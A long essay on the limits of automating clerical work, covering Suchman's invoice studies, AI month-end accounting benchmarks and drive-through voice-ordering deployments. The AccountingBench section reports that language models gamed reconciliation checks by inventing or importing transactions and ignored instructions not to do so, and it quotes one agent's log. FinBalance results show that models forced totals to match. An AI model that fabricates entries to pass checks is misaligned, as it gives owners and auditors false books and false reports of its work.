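The sociologist Harold Garfinkel wanted to know how a psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose its patients, and he expected to find the answer in its files. His team went through 661 cases. They could read the patient's sex directly from the file in 99.5% of them and age in 91%, but occupation was missing in 56% and education in 61%. He dropped income, birthplace and many other items because the files contained too little about them. Carelessness seemed a poor explanation, because he heard that other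 clinics had the same problem and attempts to correct it tended to fail.

Part of his explanation is the effort of collecting information. A nurse can note a patient's sex at a glance, but a full work history takes time, and nobody knows whether anyone will ever need it. Staff can also distort a case by filling in a form as instructed, because they may have to answer "yes" or "no" when they know that neither is fair. Frank notes can damage a career or the clinic.

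His main explanation is that clinic staff kept the files so that, if someone later questioned a patient's treatment, they could show that the clinic had met its obligations. Scattered notes could be enough for that, provided the reader knew the patient, the people who wrote the notes and how the clinic worked. An outsider wants to read the files like a record of instalment payments, which any trained reader can understand and check for completeness.

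Garfinkel's model of a complete record comes from bookkeeping, so his argument applies less strongly to accounts payable. Suchman also notes that accounting offices have much more explicit standards for their records than psychiatric clinics. Nothing suggests that anyone had a good reason for losing page 1 of K's invoice. Accounting staff can also record some of the history they would otherwise have to remember. *Vignette 1*, which describes fieldwork by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock at a catering firm, reports that staff stamped, initialled and coded each invoice as it went round the office, so a colleague could see almost at a glance what had happened to it.

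Still, accounting software has to deal with both kinds of gap, and a blank field often doesn't show which kind it is. Software that stops at every blank will hold up orders that were fine, but if it ignores blanks, it will miss cases like the lost page.

### What happens when staff follow the rules exactly

In a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action, staff follow the written rules to the letter to slow the work down. If the rules fully described the job, staff who did this would get as much done as usual.

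According to Perkbox's *Getting to grips with work-to-rule action*, the British rail union ASLEF advised its members in 1972 to "strictly observe" their employer's rulebook during a dispute over working conditions, and every train ran late, by up to a few hours. The employer argued in court that this was a breach of contract. The union answered that nobody could break a contract by obeying the employer's own rules. The Court of Appeal, under Lord Denning, ruled against the union because employees who apply the rules in a way designed to disrupt the business are not doing what they agreed to do.

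The delays suggest that trains normally ran on time partly because staff did not apply every rule literally. But this account comes from Perkbox, which sells employee benefits and gives no detailed figures, and the delays may have had other causes. Strikers want to cause delay, so where a rule is vague they can choose the slowest reading. Unions often ban overtime as well, which would reduce output even if staff applied the rules as usual.

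A drop in output also does not show what staff usually do instead. They may use good judgement that no rulebook contains, or they may skip checks that the rulebook requires. If they skip checks, the employer could restore normal output by deleting a few rules, without learning anything about tacit knowledge. The order software that Strong and Miller studied is cleaner evidence in one respect, because the work slowed when the company enforced its own official policy, and nobody was trying to cause delay.

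### Unwritten or unwritable

K relied on unwritten knowledge, much of which could have gone into a manual. The manual could have included instructions to check that every page of an invoice was present, look for missing orders in the problem pile, and compare the tax with the goods listed. A note on the supplier's record could have explained the number on the supplier's invoice. Collins calls this relational knowledge. A program could even do the tax check easily. If the tax differs from the tax rate times the total of the taxable goods listed, something is missing or wrong.

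Strong and Miller's company did turn some of its staff's work into rules. It developed an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts, to assign components to factories. The version for mid-range products was right on about 98% of the orders it received. The version for large products covered only 80%, because the rest were complex and rare, perhaps unique, and rules for them would have been hard to write and keep up to date. Developers and order processors seem to have decided that people could handle those orders more cheaply.

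Suchman treats the gap between a procedure and the work of carrying it out as "an irremediable fact", and regards trying to close it as an endless task, because someone always has to decide what a general rule means in a particular case. Even if the manual told clerks to compare the tax with the goods, a mismatch could mean a missing page, a tax-exempt item or a mistake by the supplier. Clerks would need further rules to tell these apart, and those rules would need interpreting too. In her later book, *Plans and Situated Actions*, she calls this dependence on context an "intractable problem" for projects that have to provide for it in advance. Heath and Luff (2009) open *Documents and professional practice* with the related point that people who write general rules are relatively ignorant of the facts those rules will have to cover.

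K and R's search gives this argument some support. The tax figure had been in the file from the start, but K used it only after she noticed the page number. Even if a manual listed every clue they used, the next case might depend on different ones.

But even if no rulebook can be complete, people may not be the only ones who can fill the gaps. K and R filled them using what they happened to know, a folder of old invoices and a plan to phone the supplier. Suchman's argument is strong against the software designers were proposing in 1983, which carried out fixed steps, but much weaker against a system that can infer an unstated fact from several documents, as K did, and then write to the supplier for the missing page. A later section covers tests of whether AI agents can do this reliably.

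Defenders can reply that the point was to highlight the work of applying procedures, not to claim that procedures are useless or cannot be improved. Schmidt, who examines the role of written procedures in work, quotes Suchman and her co-author Wynn as saying that their aim is "not to critique procedural formulations" but to draw attention to this work. That position is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether people or machines do the work, so it does not support the claim that full automation is impossible.

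Garfinkel's clinic comes closer to showing a limit in principle. Its staff could not have recorded everything a later reader might need, because nobody knew what that reader would ask. But this limits human readers too. A staff member has an advantage over a computer only if they remember something about the patient that is not in the file.

The list of important customers is a different kind of obstacle. An experienced order processor could probably have written it out in a few minutes, but a written list would have contradicted the official policy and given every salesperson a reason to lobby for a place on it. Strong and Miller think management was reasonable both to tell the public that it served orders first come, first served and to want no trouble with its biggest accounts. To automate the decision, even with a more capable computer, the company would have had to put the list in writing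 or stop favouring those customers.

A company may not learn a rule by asking staff, even when the rule is easy to state and nobody minds stating it. Suchman recorded conversations because people reconstruct their work when interviewed, and K might well have described her job as matching invoices to orders without mentioning tax or page numbers. Watching staff handle problem cases should uncover more of these rules, though some will be out of date. At the company Strong and Miller studied, staff were still making special checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problems had stopped.

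## Closing a company's books month after month

When a clerk codes an invoice wrongly, the entry stays in the company's books, and whoever prepares next month's accounts builds on it. Companies usually close their books once a month by updating and checking their records before reporting results. Lee's *AI In Accounting* describes the aim as making the internal records match the bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers.

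### What a monthly close involves

The accountant first records every transaction. In double-entry bookkeeping, each entry has two equal sides, so a $500 payment for advertising takes $500 out of the bank account and adds $500 to advertising expense. The accountant has to choose the expense account, just as when coding an invoice, but a close also covers wages, card payments and money from customers.

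The accountant then reconciles the books with the bank statement. The two balances often differ even when neither is wrong, because a payment may be in the books before it leaves the bank. If the books show $48,000 and the statement shows $49,500, the accountant has to find the payments that make up the $1,500 difference.

The accountant then adjusts for timing. Under accrual accounting, a company records income in the month it earns it and costs in the month it incurs them, regardless of when the cash moves. If the bill for January's electricity comes in February, the accountant estimates the cost and records it in January as an accrual. If a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's subscription, only $1,000 is January income. The other $11,000 is deferred revenue, a liability, because the company still has to provide the service.

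Finally, the closing balances become the next month's opening balances. Income and expense accounts restart at zero each financial year, but the balances for the bank account, debts and deferred revenue carry over. An error in one of these balances can last until someone corrects it.

### AccountingBench

In summer 2025 Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, published AccountingBench, a test of whether language models could close a real company's books for several months in a row. Penrose used a year of financial data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' books with a certified public accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025).

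Members of the Penrose team described the set-up in a Hacker News discussion that the website frontpage reproduces. Each model could query the company's database, run Python code and build its own tools. It started with the company's list of accounts and eight months of past entries as examples. The team cleared the model's working context every month, but the model could still look up its earlier decisions and comments. The team ran each experiment three times and charted only the most accurate run.

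Some models could not close even one month. Claude and Grok 4 did reasonably well for the first few months. At the end of the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Twelve monthly errors of 1% in the same direction would add up to only 12%, so at least some of the later errors must have been larger than the early ones.

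The team said the models started well because they could copy the treatment of similar past transactions and because the opening balances were correct, which made any discrepancy easy to trace. In later months, a model might find that a bank account's opening balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It would then tend either to do nothing or to process the new transactions without removing duplicates, which made the next month's opening balance worse.

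When a reconciliation failed, the models sometimes made the numbers agree by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones. One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The team had explicitly told the models not to game the checks, which helped at first, but the models eventually stopped following the instruction. The team saw the errors as closer to reward hacking than to simple hallucination. In reward hacking, a system satisfies a measure without doing the work the measure stands for.

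Human bookkeepers also force books to balance, using what accountants call a plug entry. AccountingBench can't show whether models do this more often than an ordinary bookkeeper would, because it treats the accountant's books as the correct answer. Penrose has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models need specialised software around them, and its team expected a more rigid set-up to score higher. On the other hand, charting the best of three runs makes the models look better than they would on a typical run.

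### How one wrong entry spreads

One small error in AccountingBench came when Claude recorded a hosting cost, the rent for servers that run the company's product, as a software subscription. Hosting is a direct cost of providing the product, so it belongs in cost of sales.

Suppose the model makes the same mistake in a company's January books. The company has sales of $20,000 a month and spends $4,000 a month on support staff, which it correctly includes in cost of sales. It pays one hosting supplier $2,000 a month from January, a second $1,000 a month from February and a third $1,000 a month from March. The model books the first supplier's January bill as office software, repeats that entry every month and books the new suppliers' bills the same way.

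| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting booked as office software | $2,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Running total in the wrong account | $2,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| True gross margin | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Gross margin in the books | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of sales. The managers see a steady 80% while the true margin falls by five points a month, and they may set prices based on the wrong figure.

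If the first month's misplaced bills come to e and the monthly amount grows by d each month, the running total after m months is

me + dm(m − 1)/2

If e is $2,000 and d is $1,000, the total is $9,000 after three months and $90,000 after twelve. If the company never adds another supplier, copying alone brings the total to $24,000 after twelve months.

The error also distorts comparisons between months, which accountants use to spot mistakes. Suppose in April someone books the $4,000 of hosting correctly. Cost of sales doubles from $4,000 to $8,000, and office software falls by $4,000. The correct entries now look wrong, and a model that relies on precedent may change them back.

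Independent errors behave differently because one month's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If nobody copies January's $2,000 mistake, it is still a $2,000 mistake in December. Twelve unrelated $2,000 mistakes partly cancel, since some push an account up and others push it down. If both directions are equally likely, the typical net error is $2,000 × √12, or about $6,900.

Some errors disappear without being corrected. If the accountant counts the whole $12,000 subscription as January income, income for the year to date is $11,000 too high at the end of January, $10,000 too high at the end of February and correct by the end of December. But the monthly reports are wrong all year. Lee notes that the models in AccountingBench tended to slip into this kind of cash-based accounting.

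### Why matching totals prove little

The hosting error would pass most routine checks. Each entry has two equal sides, and even the total profit is right, because cost of sales and office software are both expenses. The bank reconciliation also works, because the company did pay the suppliers and a reconciliation tests only the bank side of each entry. If a company has 20 expense accounts, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, ways to code ten payments, and all of them produce the same bank balance.

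An invented transaction can also make the books match the bank statement. Suppose the bank balance in the books is $1,500 too high because nobody recorded the rent. Recording a fictitious $1,500 travel payment would close the gap, just as recording the rent would. If someone later finds the rent bill and records it, the balance will be $1,500 too low, and the correction will seem to have caused the problem.

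Two records can also agree because both leave out the same thing. In the law-firm task described earlier, from the test by Benchek and colleagues, the ledger of client advances and the general ledger both showed zero because neither included the lawyers' fees.

Checks are still useful, because a mismatch proves something is wrong. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a check helps and what drawbacks it can have. They gave six models 710 sets of synthetic business documents, with one run per set. For 480 sets, the model had to write the accounting entries and a balance sheet. The other 230 contained a contradiction, such as an invoice with a wrong total, and the model had to identify it instead of producing accounts.

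The best model, GPT-5, got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Several models wrote much better entries than their balance sheets suggested. DeepSeek Chat got 7% of the balance sheets right, but when Tumpati and colleagues had a program add up the model's entries, 47% were right. Ordinary accounting software does this addition automatically, so that part of the failure is easy to fix.

In a further experiment on a smaller set, the program showed the model where its balance sheet disagreed with its entries and let it revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested, but the models got worse at identifying contradictory documents. Their success rates on those cases fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last drop could be due to chance. These figures are rough because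 the set had only 23 contradictory cases. The models probably got worse because they responded to a message about mismatched totals by making the totals match instead of checking whether the documents could be trusted.

Even when Gemini 3 Flash recorded an entry with the right account and amount, it cited the wrong documents about half the time. An auditor who followed those citations would not find support for the entry. Firmer instructions about citations barely helped.

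### How newer models do

General-purpose models have improved at sorting transactions, which means fewer errors to copy. Public Accountant cites a 2025 white paper by Digits, an accounting software company, in which none of 19 models sorted more than 70% of 17,792 real transactions correctly. In a later test by Digits, the best general-purpose model reached 87% with extra context. The software company DualEntry reports a similar rise on a wider range of accounting tasks. In its *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, none of 19 models scored above 70%, while the top score in its *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) was 85%. Both companies sell alternatives to using a general-purpose model on its own, and their tests may have changed between rounds.

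Longer workflows remain harder. *Finch* (2025) took 172 finance and accounting workflows from real companies' emails and spreadsheet histories, and GPT 5.1 Pro completed 38.4% of them. The test by Benchek and colleagues covers the rest of a month-end close as well as data entry, with 61 reconciliations, 28 explanations of why figures had changed, and 45 tasks involving accruals and similar schedules. Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria, but it got everything right in only 9.5% of single attempts. Its lowest score was 51.0%, on accruals and schedules. On 58% of the tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt.

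Benchek and colleagues kept only hard tasks from a pool of 599 candidates. Leading models had scored consistently high on the full pool, which suggests that they can already handle much of the ordinary close but not its difficult cases. In seven of the 74 failures the researchers analysed, a model worked out a correct intermediate result and later dropped or contradicted it.

Each company in the test is frozen at a single month-end, with expert-reviewed records, so a model never has to work with the consequences of its mistakes in the next month. The test therefore can't show whether the drift in AccountingBench persists, and there appears to be no published rerun of AccountingBench with 2026 models.

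The closest recent evidence comes from document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 fields. In the accounting example, a model split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back together. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. Each edit took place in a new session, so errors carried over only through the documents.

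GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after two edits but 71.5% after twenty. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 80.9% after twenty. About four-fifths of GPT 5.4's loss came from occasional round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points, rather than from steady small damage. Good early results also predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but ended at 48% and 64%.

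The leading models of early 2026 still accumulated errors, though far fewer than the earlier GPT-4o, which preserved only 14.7% after twenty edits. These averages cover all 52 fields, most of which have little to do with accounting. Accounting software can prevent this kind of damage by locking past entries so that a model can only add new ones, but the model can still copy a past entry that was wrong.

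### AI with an accountant checking it

Firms that use AI for the close usually keep an accountant in charge, whose review can limit how far errors accumulate. If new mistakes add n to the total error each month, and the reviewer fixes a share c of the error left from earlier months, the total levels off at n/c. With $2,000 of new errors a month and a reviewer who fixes a quarter of the old ones, the total never exceeds $8,000. Without review, it reaches $24,000 after a year. But a reviewer who approves an entry because it matches last month's will miss copied errors, so c is close to zero for those errors.

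For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Their outline, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, describes AI software that sorts transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts, and that clients began using at different times. This let Choi and Xie compare firms that had already adopted the software with firms that had not, although early adopters may differ in other ways.

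Public Accountant reports that users finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner, moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality, and kept ledgers with 12% more detail. Quality did not fall. The survey is weaker evidence than the transaction records. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out that almost all the respondents used the partner company's software, so the survey probably missed accountants who had tried it and given up.

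The benefit depended on who checked the software's answers. According to Stanford GSB, where Choi works, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its answers even when it had flagged them as uncertain. The study found early signs that AI errors could pass through human review as a result. CFO Dive reports that 62% of accountants surveyed were concerned about errors and inaccuracy.

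Few companies have handed finance work to agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that close to 7% of US finance chiefs use agents in day-to-day operations, mostly for structured tasks with clear rules. Even at OpenAI, closing the books still involved recurring manual work when the finance team set a goal of a "zero-day close", in which reconciled accounts would be available at any moment.

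## Taking drive-through orders

By late 2026 voice software was taking millions of drive-through orders a month in the United States. Staff still had to take over some of them, though order-taking looks easier to automate than a month-end close. Orders are short, and every restaurant has a written menu with fixed prices. A wrong order also usually spoils one meal, whereas a wrong entry in a company's books can distort its accounts for months.

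### What the order-taker has to handle

During the dinner rush, one Taco Bell worker wears a headset, takes orders from a line of cars and repeats them back over the noise of the road. According to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026), this is the hardest job in the restaurant at that hour.

An order-taker has to work out what customers mean as well as recognise their words. Suppose a father orders two chicken combos and a children's meal. Someone in the back shouts "no pickles" as a lorry goes past. The father says, "Actually, make one of those a large," and then asks whether he can use a coupon and whether the restaurant still has lemonade. The order-taker has to work out whose meal should have no pickles and which item should be large. They also have to realise that the father is changing a combo he has already ordered, not adding a third.

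Software sometimes gets this wrong. Intouch Insight sends mystery shoppers, people paid to pose as ordinary customers, to restaurants. One shopper quoted in its *Emerging Experiences* (2025) said the software added five salads to the order, and the shopper had to speak up before an employee confirmed one of each item. Combos cause a similar problem because they come with a default side, and a request for another side can either replace it or add to it. In the company's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), a shopper who wanted chili instead of fries ended up paying for both.

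Some of the information needed to take an order is in the kitchen. If the lemonade has run out, the software will keep selling it until someone records that it is gone, much as an invoice can be held up because nobody entered the goods receipt. At Bojangles, a fried-chicken chain, staff can tell the ordering assistant, Bo-Linda, which items are out of stock, and it tells customers. Other exceptions follow unwritten rules. Coupons have printed terms, but a manager may let staff accept one that expired yesterday.

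Customers also place joke orders. One Taco Bell customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. An employee would know at once that this was a joke and wouldn't fill the order. A programmer could cap the number of cups, but the next joke order might be for something else.

The order-taker also has to recover from misunderstandings. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Alex Susskind, a Cornell professor who studies restaurants, phoned a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI assistant kept treating his order as two pizzas, however often he corrected it, so he went to the restaurant in person. Staff told him the system had a bug, which the restaurant later fixed.

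Taking an order depends much less on a particular company's history than coding an invoice does. Most of what the order-taker needs to know is on the menu or in the conversation. But the order-taker has no time to investigate, because the driver is waiting for an answer with other cars behind. K, the clerk in Suchman's study, could put an invoice aside and search the files.

### McDonald's, Presto and Taco Bell

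McDonald's tested voice ordering with IBM at more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 it ended the two-year partnership and planned to remove the systems by the end of July (Morris, 2024, *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*). The company said the test had some successes but that it wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly". Videos of badly botched orders had spread online, but they don't establish how many orders went wrong.

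The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, made misleading statements to investors about its product, Presto Voice (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). The company had said that Presto Voice eliminated human order-taking and had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%.

Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit ran on technology from another supplier, Hi Auto. Presto then began installing its own version at other customers' restaurants. This version turned the driver's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India. The workers entered every order, and the software turned each confirmation into speech for the driver. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but people still had to enter about 70% of its orders.

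The rate above 95% counted only interventions by restaurant staff. By that measure, a system can look almost fully automated even if off-site workers enter every order. In January 2023 one Presto executive objected internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". The off-site workers resembled the hidden workers Gray and Suri describe, except that they handled ordinary orders as well as exceptions.

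Presto settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. In 2024 it had introduced a version without remote workers. According to Restaurant Dive, this version would call on restaurant staff only when it detected that it couldn't complete an order.

Taco Bell's difficulties came after a much larger rollout. By August 2025 it had voice AI at more than 500 restaurants, and some customers had complained about glitches or felt uncomfortable with it, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. Dane Mathews, the chain's technology chief, said it was still "really, really early". The company was considering which tasks to give to the software and which to staff. Within a year it had expanded the technology to almost 900 restaurants.

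### What mystery shoppers found

Intouch's visits are the best public evidence on how these systems perform, because its shoppers arrive unannounced and check the food they receive. Intouch sells research to restaurant chains, but it doesn't supply the ordering software.

For Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), shoppers made 165 visits to each of 13 chains in June and July 2025. They made another 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI, 40 at each of three chains. The software took the whole order on 72% of these visits, handed over to an employee on 21% and only greeted the customer on 7%. Employees usually stepped in because the software couldn't handle a customisation, answer a question or deal with an unavailable item.

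When the software took the whole order, 81% of orders were right, compared with 95% when an employee took over, even though the orders that needed help were probably harder. This suggests that handing over to an employee works, but employees took over in only 21% of the 120 visits. That is about 25 orders, of which about one was wrong, and three more mistakes would have cut the share that were right to about 84%.

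Multiplying 72% by 81% gives an end-to-end completion rate of 58%. The fair comparison is with the 87% of orders that were accurate in the main study, where people took most of the orders, rather than with 100%, because the kitchen can also make mistakes. Intouch counts an order as accurate only if the main item, side, drink and special requests are all right.

Customisation problems accounted for 62% of the wrong AI orders, or about 11% of all orders at the AI restaurants. Intouch calls this the technology's greatest weakness. Staff did better, but customisation was also their main source of error. In the main study, 51% of inaccurate orders, or about 7% of all orders, involved changes to the ice in a drink.

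Intouch had made a similar set of 120 visits in January 2025, and it made another in June and July 2026. The table compares all three. The last column shows accuracy in Intouch's main study, which for the January 2025 visits is the 2024 study.

| AI visits | AI took the whole order | AI and an employee both took part | Other visits | Accuracy at AI sites | Accuracy in main study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
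| January 2025 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 83% | 89% |
| June–July 2025 | 72% | 21% | 7% | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| June–July 2026 | 64% | 13% | 23% | 90.8% | 89.3% |

The software's completion rate fell between 2025 and 2026 if all visits are counted, but rose if visits without AI are excluded. On 28 of the 120 visits in 2026, the software took no part in the order, although the restaurants were reported to be using it. Some may not have had it, or staff may have switched it off. The software finished 77 of the other 92 orders, or 84%, compared with 77% in both 2025 studies. If staff switch it off when it is struggling, some of the visits without it should count as failures.

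The accuracy figure also covers all 120 visits, because 90.8% matches 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number of correct orders out of 92 gives that percentage. It includes 28 orders that the software played no part in, so it doesn't measure the AI's accuracy.

Only 11 of the 120 orders were wrong, so the share of its 92 orders that the software completed correctly without help must be between 72% and 84%. The lower figure assumes that the software took all 11 wrong orders by itself, leaving 66 correct orders completed without help. The higher figure assumes that it took none of them. The equivalent rate for summer 2025 is about 63%. The software therefore seems to have improved, although with samples this small even a gain of nine points could be due to chance.

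Small samples also make it hard to say whether AI restaurants now do better than others. With 109 correct orders out of 120, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%, which easily includes the main study's 89.3%. The rise from 82.5% to 90.8% is a larger difference, but chance could just about produce it too. In 2024, Intouch Insight reported 95% accuracy for visits on which shoppers merely believed they had spoken to an AI. Taken literally, these figures mean that accuracy at AI restaurants fell from 95% to 83% and then rose to 91% in two years.

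The choice of chains also affects the results. The January 2025 visits included Bojangles, while the 2026 visits were to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. In summer 2025, service at the AI restaurants was about 20 seconds faster than the average for all 13 chains, some of which are slow whoever takes the order. In 2026 Intouch compared the AI restaurants with others from the same three chains, and the average visit took 5 minutes 14 seconds with AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds without.

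In summer 2025, 34% of customers at AI restaurants had to repeat their order, compared with 22% in the main study. In 2026, nearly three in ten customers at AI restaurants still had to repeat part of their order.

PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) gives a much lower completion rate for 2026. It cites a report by QSR Magazine, a trade publication, in which AI completed 40% of orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's without an employee, twice the previous year's rate. Intouch studied the same chains, but its counts give 84% or 64%, and its rate for the previous year was far from 20%.

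QSR Magazine may have used a narrower definition. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) lists "Automation vs. true AI ordering" as a separate topic, so the 40% might exclude some automated orders that Intouch counted among the 77. QSR may also have made a mistake, since about 20% was the share of orders the software handed over in 2025, not the share it completed. Without a definition, readers can't use the figure to judge how fast the technology is improving.

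### Why the chains' rates differ so much

Employees seem to have stepped in far less often at Bojangles than at its rivals. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* gives intervention rates of 3% for Bojangles, 30% for Taco Bell and 33% for Wendy's, which correspond to 1, 12 and 13 interventions in 40 visits per chain. Intouch made the visits in January 2025, about a year and a half before Taco Bell reached 890 sites.

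Taco Bell and Wendy's differ by only one order, which is too little to be meaningful. The gap between Bojangles and the other two is probably too large to be chance, even with only 40 visits to each chain. The Next Web attributes it to the maturity of the system from Bojangles' supplier, Hi Auto, but the article reads much like an advertisement for Hi Auto.

But the article leaves out accuracy, which Intouch measured on the same visits:

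| Chain | Visits with an intervention | Correct orders | Most that could be both correct and unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 1 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Taco Bell | 12 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Wendy's | 13 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 27 of 40 |

Bojangles had the fewest interventions but also the fewest correct orders. Its end-to-end completion rate was at most 78%, compared with at most 70% for Taco Bell and 68% for Wendy's. Bojangles may still have been ahead, but by far less than the intervention rates suggest.

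The chains may have differed in how readily their software handed orders to employees. Suppose that 80 of every 100 orders are easy and the software gets 90% of them right. The other 20 are hard, and the software gets half of them right, while an employee would get 95% right. If the software hands over all the hard orders, the intervention rate is 20% and 91 orders are right. If it never hands over an order, the intervention rate is zero and 82 are right. A chain could therefore halve its interventions by having the software hand over only half of the hard orders, but customers would get more wrong meals.

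A shopper also can't tell whether a person is helping remotely. The SEC found that when Presto was licensing Hi Auto's system, around 2021, Presto's executives understood that human agents supported it "to some extent." This doesn't show that anyone was helping Bo-Linda in January 2025, but an intervention rate based on what customers notice couldn't rule it out.

The test orders may have suited one menu better than another. Each shopper had to order a main item, a side and a drink, and to customise something. A change to a taco with several fillings may be harder to process than a request for a different sauce with chicken. The rates are also a limited guide to ordinary business, because many real customers change nothing and others order for a whole family.

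### Where the chains stood in late 2026

Most of the large deployments were growing. Taco Bell had voice AI at more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by July 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) reports that Bo-Linda, Bojangles' voice AI, is in nearly 500 restaurants, with another 100 planned by mid-2027, and cites a news release for a "98% success rate". If success means that no employee stepped in, that rate is close to the one Intouch found in January 2025, when nine of 40 Bojangles orders were still wrong.

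Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands under one owner, take 1.1 million orders a month with voice AI. The system can follow a driver who switches from English to Spanish mid-order. PYMNTS reports that the company plans to have it in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027, and that the share of orders needing crew help has halved since January. How much crew time this frees depends on the starting share, since a fall from 30% to 15% would free far more than a fall from 6% to 3%.

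McDonald's is trying again to automate drive-through orders, this time with a voice agent called Archy, part of its new restaurant system, ArchIQ. The US rollout starts in 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports the company's own figure of over 90% accuracy. Verdict Foodservice quotes a post in which a franchise owner said that 90% of orders had needed no "human escalations". These figures measure different things, because an order can go through without an employee and still be wrong.

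ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window. This should catch a missing burger, but it can't catch a misheard order, because the bag will match what the software entered. The weight check resembles the bank reconciliation in the previous section, which tests only one side of each entry.

Despite these rollouts, only 6% of restaurants used AI for customer orders, according to a February 2026 industry report cited by Restaurant Dive. That figure includes many restaurants without a drive-through. Among the big chains, Chick-fil-A has ruled out AI drive-through ordering (Betz, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*, October 2026).

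### When the software fails

A restaurant may keep an employee on the headset because the software can't finish every order. In the 2026 visits, an employee took part in 15 of the 92 orders that involved the software (16%), which supports this explanation.

Even if employees rarely have to step in, someone has to be available throughout the day, because nobody knows in advance which orders will need help. Bojangles' million orders a week at about 500 restaurants come to roughly 290 a day for each restaurant. If employees step in on 3% of orders, that is about nine interventions a day. At 16%, it is 46, or nearly three an hour over a 16-hour day.

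Most of these failures, unlike some in accounts payable, don't happen because the software lacks knowledge that only long-serving staff have. A driver who asks for chili instead of fries has given the software all the information it needs, so better speech recognition and better handling of corrections should help directly. The 2026 results and the fall in handovers at Checkers and Rally's are consistent with this. A later section covers the cost of handling the rarest orders.

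### When customers prefer people

A chain might keep human order-takers even if the software never made a mistake. Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, says the company keeps them for hospitality, while it explores using AI behind the scenes. Its employees often stand outside with tablets, taking orders and directing cars. Susskind told Sataua that this contact with employees makes the wait more tolerable.

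In Intouch's 2026 study, Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-throughs of the 13 chains, at just over seven minutes a visit, but 98% of its customers were satisfied. This shows that a chain can do well without the fastest service, though it doesn't prove that Cathy is right, because the customers may have been satisfied with the food rather than the conversation.

*Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems* (Hong, 2026) reports research by the advisory firm Metrigy in which about 80% of consumers preferred human order-takers. About 22% preferred dealing with AI agents, while businesses believed the figure was around 40%. The share preferring AI rose by more than four points between the first and second quarters of 2026.

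Customers who prefer a person may still be willing to order from a machine. Restaurant Dive cites a finding that about six in ten millennials and Gen Z consumers would order from an AI bot. Intouch's mystery shoppers didn't seem to mind the AI much once they were at the speaker. In 2026, 94.2% were satisfied at the AI restaurants, compared with 93.8% in the main study. The gap was wider in summer 2025, at 97% compared with 91%, which Intouch attributes partly to novelty. But mystery shoppers go where they are sent, so these figures miss any customers who stay away because of the AI.

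Part of the preference may come from bad experiences. A Metrigy analyst told Hong that AI "still messes up quite a bit" and that customers remember the mistakes. If so, some of the preference should fade as the software improves, though a wish for human contact might remain. A human order-taker is part of what Chick-fil-A sells, and a higher completion rate wouldn't change that.

### When the employee is needed anyway

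Besides taking orders, drive-through staff have to pour drinks, pack bags, take payment and hand over the food. On a quiet afternoon, one person may do all of this while wearing the headset. If software takes the orders, that person has less to do, but the restaurant still needs them for the other jobs and pays them the same wages.

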